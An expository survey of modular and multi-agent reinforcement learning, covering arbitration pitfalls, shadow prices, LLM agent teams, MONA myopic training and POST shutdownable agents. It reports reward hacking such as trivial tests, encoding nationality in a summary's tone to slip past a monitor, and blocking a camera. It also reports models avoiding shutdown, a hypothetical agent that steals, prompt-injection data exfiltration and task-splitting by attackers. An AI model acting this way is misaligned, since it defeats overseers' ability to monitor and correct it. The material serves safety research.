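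Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, described an agent built from modules that each have their own reward function and learn by trial and error. For every available action, each module estimates the action's Q-value, which is how much reward the module will collect from that action and everything that follows. A central arbitrator adds up the modules' Q-values for each action and chooses the action with the highest sum.

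By adding the modules' scores, an arbitrator can find compromises that it would miss if it received only their recommendations. Suppose the speed module gives the main road 10 points, a side street 9 and the towpath 0, while the battery module gives them 0, 9 and 10. If each module recommended only its top-scoring route, the arbitrator would have to choose between the main road and the towpath, which each total 10 points. With the scores, it can choose the side street, which totals 18.

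### An agent that waits for ever

The sum can mislead the arbitrator if the modules make incompatible assumptions about the future. Suppose an agent has three actions. "Left" gives module A 10 points, "right" gives module B 10 points, and either one ends the task. "Wait" gives no points and leads to the same choice one step later. Both modules use a discount factor of 0.9, so 10 points in the next step count as 9 now.

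If each module assumes that it will get its way after the wait, the scores are as follows.

| Action | Module A | Module B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Right | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The agent waits. It then faces the same scores again, so it waits for ever and earns nothing.

The arbitrator takes both modules into account when it chooses the current action. The scores it uses are narrowly bracketed, because each module's forecast leaves out the other module's influence on later actions. The agent can't go both left and right, so the two forecasts can't both come true. In general, the sum of the modules' separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of their combined value. In this example, the sum of the maxima is 20 and the maximum combined value is 10.

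Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, give the general condition. If left pays r₁, right pays r₂ and the discount factor is γ, the agent waits for ever whenever

γ(r₁ + r₂) > the larger of r₁ and r₂.

The agent can get stuck even when the rewards are unequal. If the reward for going left is 10 and γ is 0.9, it gets stuck once the reward for going right exceeds about 1.1. Breaking ties at random wouldn't help, because waiting scores higher than both alternatives.

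An agent can also get stuck when it has no "wait" action. For example, a game character might have a wall to the south and a fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. Each fruit has its own module and is worth 1 point. A step toward any fruit brings it closer but moves the character further from the other two, so at γ = 0.9 it scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 2.36. Walking into the wall keeps all three fruits at the same distance and scores 3 × 0.9² = 2.43, so the character keeps walking into the wall.

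Laroche and colleagues observed this in Pac-Boy, a maze game with up to 75 fruits and two ghosts. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the character went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, it played almost optimally. A lower γ gives later rewards less weight, so the modules' incompatible forecasts have less effect on the choice of move. But it also gives distant fruit very little weight, and play at γ = 0.4 became unstable when the researchers added noise to the rewards.

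Some tasks don't have this problem. A scheduling task, for example, may have no action that sets any job back by more than one idle turn. Laroche and colleagues prove that an agent can't get stuck in this way if no action sets any of its modules back by more than that.

### Learning from what the agent actually does

Russell and Zimdars' remedy is to change how the modules learn. They compare two standard learning rules, Q-learning and Sarsa. After each step, a module moves its score for the last action towards a target:

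- Q-learning: the reward, plus γ times the module's score for its own favourite next action.
- Sarsa: the reward, plus γ times the module's score for the action that the agent actually takes next.

With Sarsa, the total value of waiting drops from 18 to at most 9, so the agent does better by moving at once. If the agent waits once and then goes left, waiting is worth 9 to module A and nothing to module B. If it waits once and then goes left or right with equal probability, waiting is worth 4.5 to each module. Waiting longer is worth even less.

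This works in general because all the modules evaluate the same next action. If the agent takes action a′ in the next state s′, then adding the Sarsa targets of all modules j gives

Σ (r_j + γ Q_j(s′, a′)) = r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where r is the total reward and Q is the summed score. The sum changes just as the score of a single learner with the total reward would. Russell and Zimdars conclude that modules using Sarsa reach a policy that is best for the agent as a whole, whereas modules using Q-learning can settle on a worse one.

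The guarantee has conditions. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, proved that a single Sarsa learner converges to the best policy if:

- there are finitely many states and actions, and the learner keeps a separate score for each pair in a table;
- it tries every action infinitely often in every state that it keeps returning to;
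- its random exploration fades, so that in the limit it always takes the action with the highest score;
- its learning steps shrink at the right rate (their sum is infinite, but the sum of their squares is finite);
- the rewards have finite variance.

Exploration has to decrease over time because Sarsa learns the value of what the agent does, including its random mistakes. In an example from Singh and colleagues, one action is worth 75.8 and another 74.9 if the agent never explores. If half of the agent's actions are exploratory, the values fall to 58.6 and 58.8, so the second action is worth more.

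In a modular agent, the modules' rewards must also add up to the total reward, and the modules must share a discount factor. Laroche and colleagues' proof further requires every module to observe the full state of the world.

That last condition is hard to meet, because designers often use modules so that each one can ignore most of the world. Pac-Boy has about 10²⁸ possible states, but each fruit module tracked only the character's position and whether its own fruit was still there. Such a module can't predict the arbitrator's next action exactly, since that depends on fruits and ghosts the module doesn't observe. Each module then has to act on a guess about the others, as in Lian's model of decisions made with different information. The guarantee no longer holds, but in Laroche and colleagues' experiments the modules always converged, and they played Pac-Boy almost optimally.

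Modules could avoid predicting the arbitrator by assuming that all later actions will be random. Their forecasts are then compatible, so the agent doesn't get stuck, but it becomes too cautious. For example, it would refuse to cross a bridge because random steps would probably take it into the water.

### A shared price for a shared budget

Sometimes each module controls its own part of a decision, and all the parts draw on one budget. The arbitrator could compare every combination of the modules' options, but giving the modules a price for each unit of the budget may be enough.

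Suppose two modules share 100 units of computing time. The first produces a benefit of 8√x points from x units, and the second produces 6√x. If there were no penalty for using time, each would request all of it. With a penalty of p points per unit, the first module maximises 8√x − px and requests 16/p² units, and the second requests 9/p².

| Price per unit | First module asks for | Second module asks for | Total |
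|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100 | 56.25 | 156.25 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 36 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 44.4 | 25 | 69.4 |

At a price of 0.5, the requests exactly use up the budget, and the total benefit is 64 + 36 = 100 points. No other split can do better, because at this price the first module's benefit minus its payment is at most 32 points, and the second's is at most 18. Together these make 50 points, and the payments add at most another 50, so the total benefit of any split is at most 100.

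Each module still considers only its own part, but the price reflects what a unit would be worth elsewhere. *The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) applies this method to a language model dividing a limited amount of reasoning among many questions. The search starts with a trial price, adds up the demand for reasoning across the questions, and raises the price if demand exceeds the budget or lowers it if some of the budget is left over. This works because the demand for reasoning on each question falls as the price rises.

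The price also shows the owner roughly how much one more unit of the budget would add to the total. *CLAUSE* (2025), a system that answers questions by searching a network of facts, uses separate prices for the size of its search, the number of steps and the amount of text it processes.

Charging each module a price of one point per $100 spent would have kept the purchasing agent from overspending on monitors and chairs. After the charge, premium monitors are worth 8 − 6.5 = 1.5 points and standard monitors 1 point, while premium chairs are worth 1 point and standard chairs 1.5. Two modules that never communicated would therefore buy premium monitors and standard chairs, which cost exactly $1,000 and give the best total.

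Self-interested agents can waste a shared resource even without a fixed budget. Suppose many agents each send a job to one of two servers. The first server always takes 60 minutes. The second takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it, and proportionally less if fewer do. The second is never slower, so everyone picks it and waits 60 minutes. If half the agents used each server, the average wait would be 45 minutes. Charging for the second server would produce that split if the agents disliked the charge as much as a 30-minute delay.

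The ratio of 60 to 45 is 4/3, the same figure that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives for the smallest congestion problem of this kind. A gap of that size means the agents are doing what their designer specified, and only a larger gap points to a failure of learning.

Prices can fail when options are indivisible. Suppose two modules share 100 units of computing time. The first has a job that needs 60 units and is worth 9 points, and the second has a job that needs all 100 and is worth 12. The best plan is to run only the second job. But the first job is worth 0.15 points per unit and the second only 0.12, so at any price the second module would pay, the first module also requests time. If the price is between 0.12 and 0.15, only the first job runs, which leaves 40 units idle and earns 3 points less than the best plan.

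They also fail when purchases are valuable only in combination. In the warehouse where output is the number of packers times the number of packing stations, suppose one module hires packers and another buys stations, with enough money for ten units in all. If each predicts that the other will buy nothing, its own purchases look worthless, so it buys nothing at any positive price. If each predicts that the other will buy five, every unit looks worth 5 points, so each module requests all ten when the price is below 5 and none when it is above. No price reliably leads the modules to buy five of each. A designer would do better to give both choices to one module.

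### When the modules' scores are not comparable

Both adding scores and charging a price assume that a point represents the same benefit in every module. Suppose someone replaces the first computing module with one that does the same work but reports ten points for every point the old one reported. At the price that balances the budget, the new module gets about 99.4 units and the other gets 0.6. Measured in the original points, the total benefit falls from 100 to about 84.

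Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, showed that no arbitrator can solve this problem in full generality. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, list five properties that an ideal arbitrator would have:

- **Universality:** it can handle any possible set of modules.
- **Unanimity:** if every module prefers the same action, it chooses that action.
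- **Independence:** how it ranks two actions doesn't depend on any third action.
- **Scale invariance:** rescaling one module's scores doesn't change its choice.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single module always gets its way.

If there are at least three actions, no arbitrator has all five properties. This follows from the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, with modules as the voters and actions as the candidates.

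Adding scores violates scale invariance. Majority voting uses only the order of each module's preferences, so rescaling doesn't affect it, but it may fail to rank the actions. If three modules rank the actions X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, then two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The agent's preferences form a cycle, like those of the academic with three contracts, even though no single module's preferences do.

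"Rescaling" here has to include moving a module's zero point as well as changing its unit. If all scores were positive and only the units were arbitrary, the arbitrator could multiply the scores instead of adding them, and doubling one module's scores would not change which action it chose. Multiplying avoids the problem for modules whose zero has a definite meaning, such as no deliveries made.

The most common solution is to give up scale invariance and design all the rewards in one unit, as Q-decomposition requires. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi partly supports this. As *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* explains, the theorem covers an agent acting for several parties who agree on how likely each outcome is. Any policy that can't be improved for one party without harming another then maximises some fixed weighted sum of their utilities.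 But someone still has to choose the weights, and modules with different information may not agree on the probabilities.

A designer can also rank the modules by priority. In *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), lower-priority modules can only influence the choice among actions that the higher-priority ones permit. Each module also learns its values under the arbitrator's actual policy, as in Sarsa. Ranking the modules relaxes non-dictatorship, which may be what the designer wants if the highest-priority module prevents collisions. A committee with vetoes also avoids comparing scores, but does so by leaving some pairs of actions unranked.

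Bhat and colleagues recommended a "benevolent dictator", an arbitrator with its own measure of what is good for the whole agent. Simpkins and Isbell built one and tested it in a small grid world, where a rabbit must find food and avoid a wolf. One module gets rewards for eating and the other for staying away from the wolf. The arbitrator gets a separate reward of 1 for eating, 0 for meeting the wolf and 0.5 for any other step, and it learns which module to put in charge in each situation.

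When the researchers multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, an agent that added its modules' scores did clearly worse, but the agent with the benevolent dictator did as well as before. The agent with the benevolent dictator also did equally well whether its modules used Sarsa or Q-learning, because it never adds their scores.

But someone now has to write a reward for the agent as a whole, which is the difficult task that modules were supposed to make easier. The arbitrator may also need to observe everything. In the grid world, each module distinguishes 625 states, while an arbitrator that sees the rabbit, the food and the wolf distinguishes 15,625. An arbitrator that puts one module in charge at a time will also miss some compromises. The delivery robot's arbitrator would choose between the main road and the towpath and never take the side street, because neither module ranks the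 side street first.

The same theorem applies when developers train a language model on the judgments of several people. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that a reward model fitted to those judgments is a rule for combining preferences, so it must lack one of the desirable properties. Developers usually don't state which property their reward model lacks.

### Teams of language-model agents

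Agents built from language models divide up a task in words, work on the parts and send each other messages. They rarely exchange Q-values. Dividing the work this way loses information that a single agent would have kept in one place, but it lets the agents work in parallel.

Whether a team of agents does better than a single agent depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and keeping the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning game where each step limits the next, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

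This is roughly what we would expect from the conditions for harmless splitting, because the financial questions are more nearly independent, while the planning steps share constraints. But the team members also shared one computing budget, so each could do less reasoning. Some of the loss on planning may come from this limit rather than from narrow bracketing.

Kim and colleagues found that systems amplified errors 17.2 times when they simply combined the outputs of independent agents, but only 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the work first. They also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent solved more than about 45% of a task's problems. That threshold comes from 2025 models and may have changed since.

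According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), Cemri and colleagues studied seven popular multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks in 2025 and found that teams often did little better than single agents. They identified fourteen kinds of failure, several of which are close to narrow bracketing, such as agents making conflicting assumptions or not passing on context that others need. Others are more basic, such as having no rule for when to stop. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) varied how much choice a system leaves to its agents. Small configuration changes had modest effects on how the teams organised themselves, while the type of task and the information that agents retained mattered more.

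**Agreeing without negotiation.** Separate decisions can come close to the best joint decision under favourable conditions. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) simulated teams of two to six robots on a grid. Each robot had to reach a different goal, and the aim was for the last robot to arrive as early as possible. Each robot used its own copy of the same language model to rank the goals, and the robots exchanged rankings once.

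If two robots wanted the same goal, each copy independently named the robot that should have it. When the copies disagreed, they tried once more, and after a second disagreement the system picked a robot at random. Giving a goal to the closer robot can slow the team down. Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. The team needs 8 steps if robot 1 takes G, but only 5 if robot 2 does.

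The researchers ran 500 trials with each of seven small open models. They compared this method with a fixed rule that always gave the goal to the robot with the lowest number. Four of the models show the range of results:

| Model | Agreement at first attempt | Average steps, fixed rule | Average steps, copies decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.06 | 13.78 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.37 | 13.74 |
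| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.13 | 15.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.26 | 17.36 |

The best possible assignment of robots to goals took 13.17 steps on average, while simply sending robots to the nearest goals took 16.11. The two Gemma models closed about four-fifths of that gap, although they settled each conflict locally and never compared all the assignments.

Agreement between copies wasn't enough for a team to do well. The Qwen copies agreed almost as often as the Gemma copies, but their first rankings led to more than twice as many conflicts, so their teams finished later. The Llama 3.1 teams did worse than the simple method even when the copies resolved the conflicts.

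The set-up made coordination easy. Every copy had the same map and goal, and the prompt for each conflict listed the payoffs and explained that the other robots were using identical models, so the copies did not have to discover that their choices affected one another. Sinishaw and colleagues therefore show that separate agents can act on the total payoff when someone spells it out for them. Agents in an ordinary workplace task can't rely on getting that explanation.

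**Losing sight of ethical limits.** When nobody states the combined effect of a team's decisions, the team may reach its business goal but neglect other concerns. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents that acted as a consultancy or a software company. Across 12 tasks, the teams achieved the business goals better than single agents did, but complied less with the ethical standards their models had been trained to follow.

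Based on the transcripts, Shen and colleagues attribute the misbehavior to two causes: agents working on a narrow part of the problem dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole, and agents that behaved well failed to correct those that didn't. If the first cause matters most, repeating the constraints in every agent's instructions should help a lot. The second needs a different remedy, such as giving an agent the job and the authority to object.

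*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cautions that neither this study nor similar ones showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Teamwork may have brought out flaws that the models already had. That matters for explaining the result, but a company that deploys such a team has the same problem either way.

### Are modular systems safer?

Some researchers argue that dividing an AI system into limited parts makes it safer. Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, in *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, propose building systems from specialised agents and deliberately restricting what each one can observe and do. Their argument has three main parts:

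- An agent with limited information and skills is less able to plan something harmful.
- An agent with limited permissions can do less damage if it fails or if someone takes control of it.
- When agents communicate through fixed, recorded formats, people can inspect the messages and trace a failure to the part that caused it.

An office assistant that can read private files, open untrusted web pages and send messages to anyone is dangerous, because instructions on a malicious web page could lead it to send the files to a stranger. Giving each of these three abilities to a separate agent, and strictly limiting what the agents can pass on, would make the attack much harder. Hyland and colleagues accept that such modular systems will be less capable for the same amount of computing, and don't claim that modules are better for every task.

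This argument is strong for harms that a single module could cause, but weaker for harms that arise only from a combination. Suppose a hospital uses three modules to share data with a research company, under the same anonymous patient numbers. One sends birth dates, another postcodes and the third diagnoses. Each list reveals little, but together they could show a particular person's illness. If each module checks only its own list, all three will approve. A price or penalty on each list wouldn't fix this, for the same reason that it doesn't fix the warehouse example.

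An attacker could also divide a task on purpose. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* describes a hacking group that encounters an unfamiliar software system. The group might ask an AI to explain the system's architecture, interpret its logs and adapt some existing code, all of which are ordinary requests. If a different module handled each request, no module would have the evidence that an attack was under way.

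A supervisor could be allowed to see everything, but if it also had full access and control, it would become the single powerful agent that the design was meant to avoid. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving coordinators narrow duties, having several of them check one another, and passing critical decisions to people. Seeing and acting can also be separated. For example, a monitor could read all three of the hospital's lists but have no power except to stop a transfer. This reduces the risk, but the monitor would still be a target for anyone who wanted the data.

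The experiments give some support to this kind of monitor. Central checking greatly reduced the spread of errors in the agent teams that Kim and colleagues studied, although those errors were mistakes in ordinary tasks, not ethical violations. In the teams that Shen and colleagues studied, well-behaved agents failed to correct the others, so a monitor probably needs explicit power to block actions.

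Restricting communication may also protect less than it seems to. The Gemma copies agreed on up to 99% of conflicts without discussing them, because each could work out what an identical copy would choose. They had a harmless goal and a prompt that listed the payoffs, which modules with a hidden shared aim would lack. Still, cutting the links between modules built from the same model doesn't guarantee that they will act independently. Using different models would make it less likely that the modules coordinate silently or all overlook the same danger.

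## Training and judging agents one step at a time

A single agent can coordinate with itself by using an early step of a task to prepare for a later one. Owners usually want this because long tasks need preparation. But an agent can also learn a plan whose early steps make sense only as preparation for something its owner doesn't want.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, usually to maximise the sum of its rewards over a whole trajectory, which is the sequence of situations and actions from the start of a task to the end. A high reward at the end makes the agent more likely to repeat all the steps that led to it, including steps that earned nothing at the time. If the final reward has a flaw, training also reinforces the steps that set the agent up to exploit it.

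Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns up to 0.1 points for the correctness of the tests and up to 1 point for the share of them that the program passes. If it writes thorough tests, it earns 0.09 for them, but its program passes only 60%, for a total of 0.69. If it writes equally correct but very easy tests, it also earns 0.09 for them, and its program passes them all, for a total of 1.09. Training on the total therefore favors easy tests, although they are no better as tests.

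*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behavior the designer doesn't want. It is multi-step if at least two of the steps were necessary for the high total and none of them was enough alone.

### Rewarding one step at a time

MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", is a form of myopic training that tries to prevent this. It works as follows:

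1. The agent takes an action and receives the immediate reward for it, r^I.
2. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer doesn't wait to see what happens. This judgement is the approval reward, r^A.
3. Training adjusts the agent to maximise r^I + r^A for that action alone.

Ordinary reinforcement learning would instead maximise

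r_1 + γr_2 + γ²r_3 + …,

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Under MONA, later rewards still train the later actions, but none of that reward flows back to the earlier ones. In the example with the tests, the easy and the thorough tests both earn 0.09, so training no longer favors the easy ones. If the overseer also recognized that thorough tests were more useful, training would favor those.

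Here the trainer imposes narrow bracketing between steps. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, because the score for each action includes the overseer's approval, which reflects what the overseer expects to follow. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true value of everything that would follow under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy for the whole task. If it equals the value of what an expert would go on to achieve, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Any loss in performance therefore comes from what the overseer fails to foresee, not from the narrow bracketing itself.

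### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, and gave both methods exactly the same rewards.

In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, wrote ten tests for a short programming problem and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Under ordinary training, Gemini learned to write tests that were trivial to satisfy, for example because they all had the same correct answer. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. When trained with MONA, it had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. Because the researchers had to tell the model to act like a bad programmer to give training something to improve, the experiment doesn't show how often models would learn to write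 trivial tests in ordinary coding.

The second environment tested whether a model would hide information from a monitor. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers invented data in which nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time.

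Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and cast doubt on those of an otherwise identical English applicant. The monitor hardly ever objected, and the decisions were more accurate than they could have been without using nationality. Changing only the nationality on the applications sharply reduced this model's performance. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as is possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

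The monitor's penalty doesn't seem to be why the model hid nationality. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still encoded it in the tone. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each step. Suppose pushing in one box takes 5 steps, while blocking the camera and pushing in both boxes takes 20. The intended plan earns 0.95 points and the camera-blocking plan earns 1.80. The agent learned to block the camera under ordinary training but not under MONA.

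In this grid, the researchers also varied how many future steps counted towards the score for each action. Counting more steps made the agent more likely to block the camera, but also helped it complete the task when the overseer's judgement was poor. Even when that judgement was very noisy, some intermediate number of steps let the agent do the task properly without blocking the camera.

These results are encouraging, but the environments were simple. The two with language models had only two steps, and the longer one was a toy problem. In a fourth environment, the researchers expected ordinary training to lead two agents to collude in a series of auctions. The agents often tried colluding but never settled on it, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

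### What the overseer has to provide

The protection depends on judging actions before their results are known. In a variation on the loan test, Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model finished the task. The hidden signals came back because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the fixed copy. A prediction market could cause the same problem if its traders noticed the signal and correctly forecast a high score.

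This requirement also limits what the agent can learn. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that top players first thought was a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues accepted this limit, and in 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because people could still detect and correct most reward hacking. They saw a stronger case for MONA when people can't judge outcomes reliably and even a few disguised failures would be unacceptable.

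MONA also doesn't prevent a bad action that earns a high reward by itself, and the agent still has an incentive to make its actions look better to the overseer than they are. Even when training doesn't reward a multi-step plan, the agent might still follow one because it learned to pursue the result in another part of its training.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), a follow-up study, examines what happens when the overseer is imperfect. In the original team's released data, the agent trained in the ordinary way hacked its reward in 91.5% of runs, while the agent trained with MONA never did and behaved as intended in 99.9%. Heath then replaced the exact approval with approval from a simple learned model. The best agent trained this way also never hacked its reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

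This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The new agents also trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most configurations were run only once. Longer training might have made the agents competent or brought the hacking back.

### Three brackets that can differ in width

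MONA narrows one bracket and leaves others alone. At least three are worth separating:

- **What the agent optimises:** the results that count towards the score for an action.
- **What the agent can foresee:** the results that it is able to predict.
- **What the overseer reviews:** the stretch of behavior that the overseer judges as a unit.

An agent trained with MONA could understand exactly how to block the camera and what it would gain by doing so. But it has no incentive to block it, because the later points don't count towards the score for the current action.

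Training on total reward can also reinforce a useful first step even if the agent doesn't understand why it works. In the loan test, the monitor could see everything the model wrote, and the model had no private space to plan in. It could still learn to signal nationality, because training rewarded summaries that led to accurate decisions.

The overseer's bracket matters because ordinary training in these tests also included a review of each step, and this didn't prevent the hacks. Each review covered only one step, while the agent's score covered both. MONA solves this by narrowing what the agent optimises. Judging the whole trajectory would also solve it, but only if the overseer could understand it.

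Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can judge accurately, but too small for the agent to do unacceptable damage within it. With a very capable agent, the steps might have to be very short.

### Comparing only runs of equal length

An agent may be able to predict when people will shut it down, and its owner may not want that prediction to affect its choices. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST). Here a trajectory is the agent's entire run, and its length is the number of steps before shutdown.

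Thornley defines preferences by behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses the first, and has no preference if it chooses at random. An agent with POST might prefer making five paperclips to making four when both runs end in a shutdown at step 3. But it would have no preference between either of these runs and one that ended at step 4, no matter how many paperclips the longer run produced. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, but it can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it.

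In practice, an agent can't be certain when it will be shut down, so each of its options is a gamble on how long it will keep running. In Thornley's main example, a misaligned agent wants only paperclips, and people want to shut it down. The agent would have to give up one paperclip to resist, but resisting would probably keep it running for another step.

| Option | If shutdown comes at step 2 | If shutdown comes at step 3 | Average total |
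|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised its average number of paperclips would resist shutdown. An agent with POST compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip instead of 0 at the first shutdown time and 3 instead of 2 at the second, so it allows shutdown. Resisting would only make one shutdown time more likely than the other, and the agent has no preference between them.

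Thornley compares this to a shop that gives away an ice cream and picks the flavor by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference between the flavors wouldn't pay a dollar to bias the wheel. If an agent with POST also meets this condition and a few others that Thornley expects of any competent agent, it will never give anything up to change the chances of different shutdown times. Thornley calls this neutrality.

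A neutral agent can still invest for the future. Suppose one option earns $1 now, and another earns nothing now but $3 at the next step if the agent is still running. The first gives $1 whether the run is short or long, while the second gives $0 in a short run and $3 in a long one. Under some further conditions, the agent adds up its scores for the different lengths, using weights that its choices can't change. It then plans ahead like someone who is certain that they can't affect when they will die. With equal weights, it chooses the second option, which scores 3 in total against 2 for the first.

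An agent with POST can consider all its choices together, but it ignores one of their effects, much as the donor set aside the effects on future generations. POST doesn't make the agent short-sighted, and strictly speaking it isn't narrow bracketing either.

### Objections to POST

Ignoring that effect can lead to much worse results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents in small grid worlds to vary the length of their runs and to collect as many coins as possible within each length. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. But in these worlds an agent can press a button to make the game longer, and sometimes this is well worth doing.

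Suppose the short game offers 1 coin and the long game offers 101. An ordinary agent always presses the button and gets 101 coins, while an agent that chooses the length at random gets 51 on average. The loss grows without limit as the long game offers more coins. The experiment's usefulness measure doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares an agent's result only with the best possible result for the length of game it played.

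Thorstad compares such an agent to a tax dodger who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off if they haven't paid. This reasoning is mistaken because it ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley replies to a similar objection that such reasoning fails only for someone who cares which outcome occurs, and an agent with POST doesn't care how long it runs.

That defends the agent's consistency, but its owner may care a lot about the 50 lost coins. An owner who knows a longer run would be worthwhile can arrange one. The loss is harder to avoid when only the agent knows this, because a neutral agent has no reason to make an effort to ask for more time unless its owner has trained it to report such cases.

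Thorstad also doubts that the trade-off is necessary. Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models, and three of them, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88–95% of runs when being shut down would have interrupted their task. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad concludes that clear instructions may often be enough. That may be true of these 2025 models, but Thornley intends POST for agents whose other safety training has failed.

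**Recklessness.** Thornley acknowledges that a neutral agent may take an action that makes its own shutdown very likely. Suppose a neutral agent cares only about its user's bank balance. It can earn $1 legally and have a 99% chance of running long enough to earn another $100, or steal $2 and have a 1% chance of running that long. The legal option yields $100 on average and stealing yields $3. But the agent steals, because stealing yields more if the run is short ($2 rather than $1) and more if it is long ($102 rather than $101).

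Thornley replies that this agent would at least let people shut it down and retrain it to avoid theft. That is a good answer if people can undo the damage, but much less reassuring if a later shutdown can't repair it.

**Commitments made in advance.** A neutral agent may also arrange to resist shutdown only if things go well. In one of Thornley's examples, before a coin toss, an agent can build a robot that will make shutdown less likely if the toss goes well. Good outcomes would then make up a larger share of the long runs, raising their average value from $2.50 to $3.33. The short runs are worth $2 either way, so a neutral agent builds the robot if it is free.

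If the robot cost $1, the averages would fall to $2.33 for long runs and $1 for short ones, and the agent wouldn't build it. Thornley expects that such commitments will usually be costly, and that a neutral agent would make them in the cheapest way, without making an effort to hide them. An agent might also block shutdown by accident, for example by building a factory on top of the only off switch. Several independent ways to shut the agent down would make this much less likely.

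### Gambling when resources run low

An agent may also ignore what happens after its run ends because its reward stops there. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that have to stop when their resources run out. Such an agent can't lose more than it has left, so it treats a disaster as a small loss. The person it works for, called the principal, may have to bear the rest of the loss.

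In one example, an AI assistant tries to maximise a user's satisfaction, and the conversation ends if the accumulated satisfaction score falls to zero. The score is now 10, and the assistant expects to give one more answer.

| Action | Possible changes in satisfaction | True average | Average the assistant counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90%: +10; 10%: −20 | 7 | 8 |
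| Give an extremely detailed answer | 95%: +10; 5%: −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The assistant counts both the −20 and the −100 as −10, because the conversation would end at that point. So it gives the extremely detailed answer, even though the moderate one is better for the user on average.

A heavier penalty wouldn't help, because the assistant would still count a worst outcome of −1,000 as −10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that a designer has to make other outcomes more attractive, and that this is certain to work only if some action leads to outcomes that the risky action can't produce. Here, the designer could raise the reward for a neutral reaction from 1 to more than 9. The assistant would then ask for more detail, which is safe but less useful than the moderate answer.

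Agents with few resources gamble when they have only a short time left to plan for. If they expect a long future, they tend to become very cautious, because they would lose all their later rewards if they ran out. In one comparison, an agent chose the risky action with a planning horizon of 100 steps but not with one of 200.

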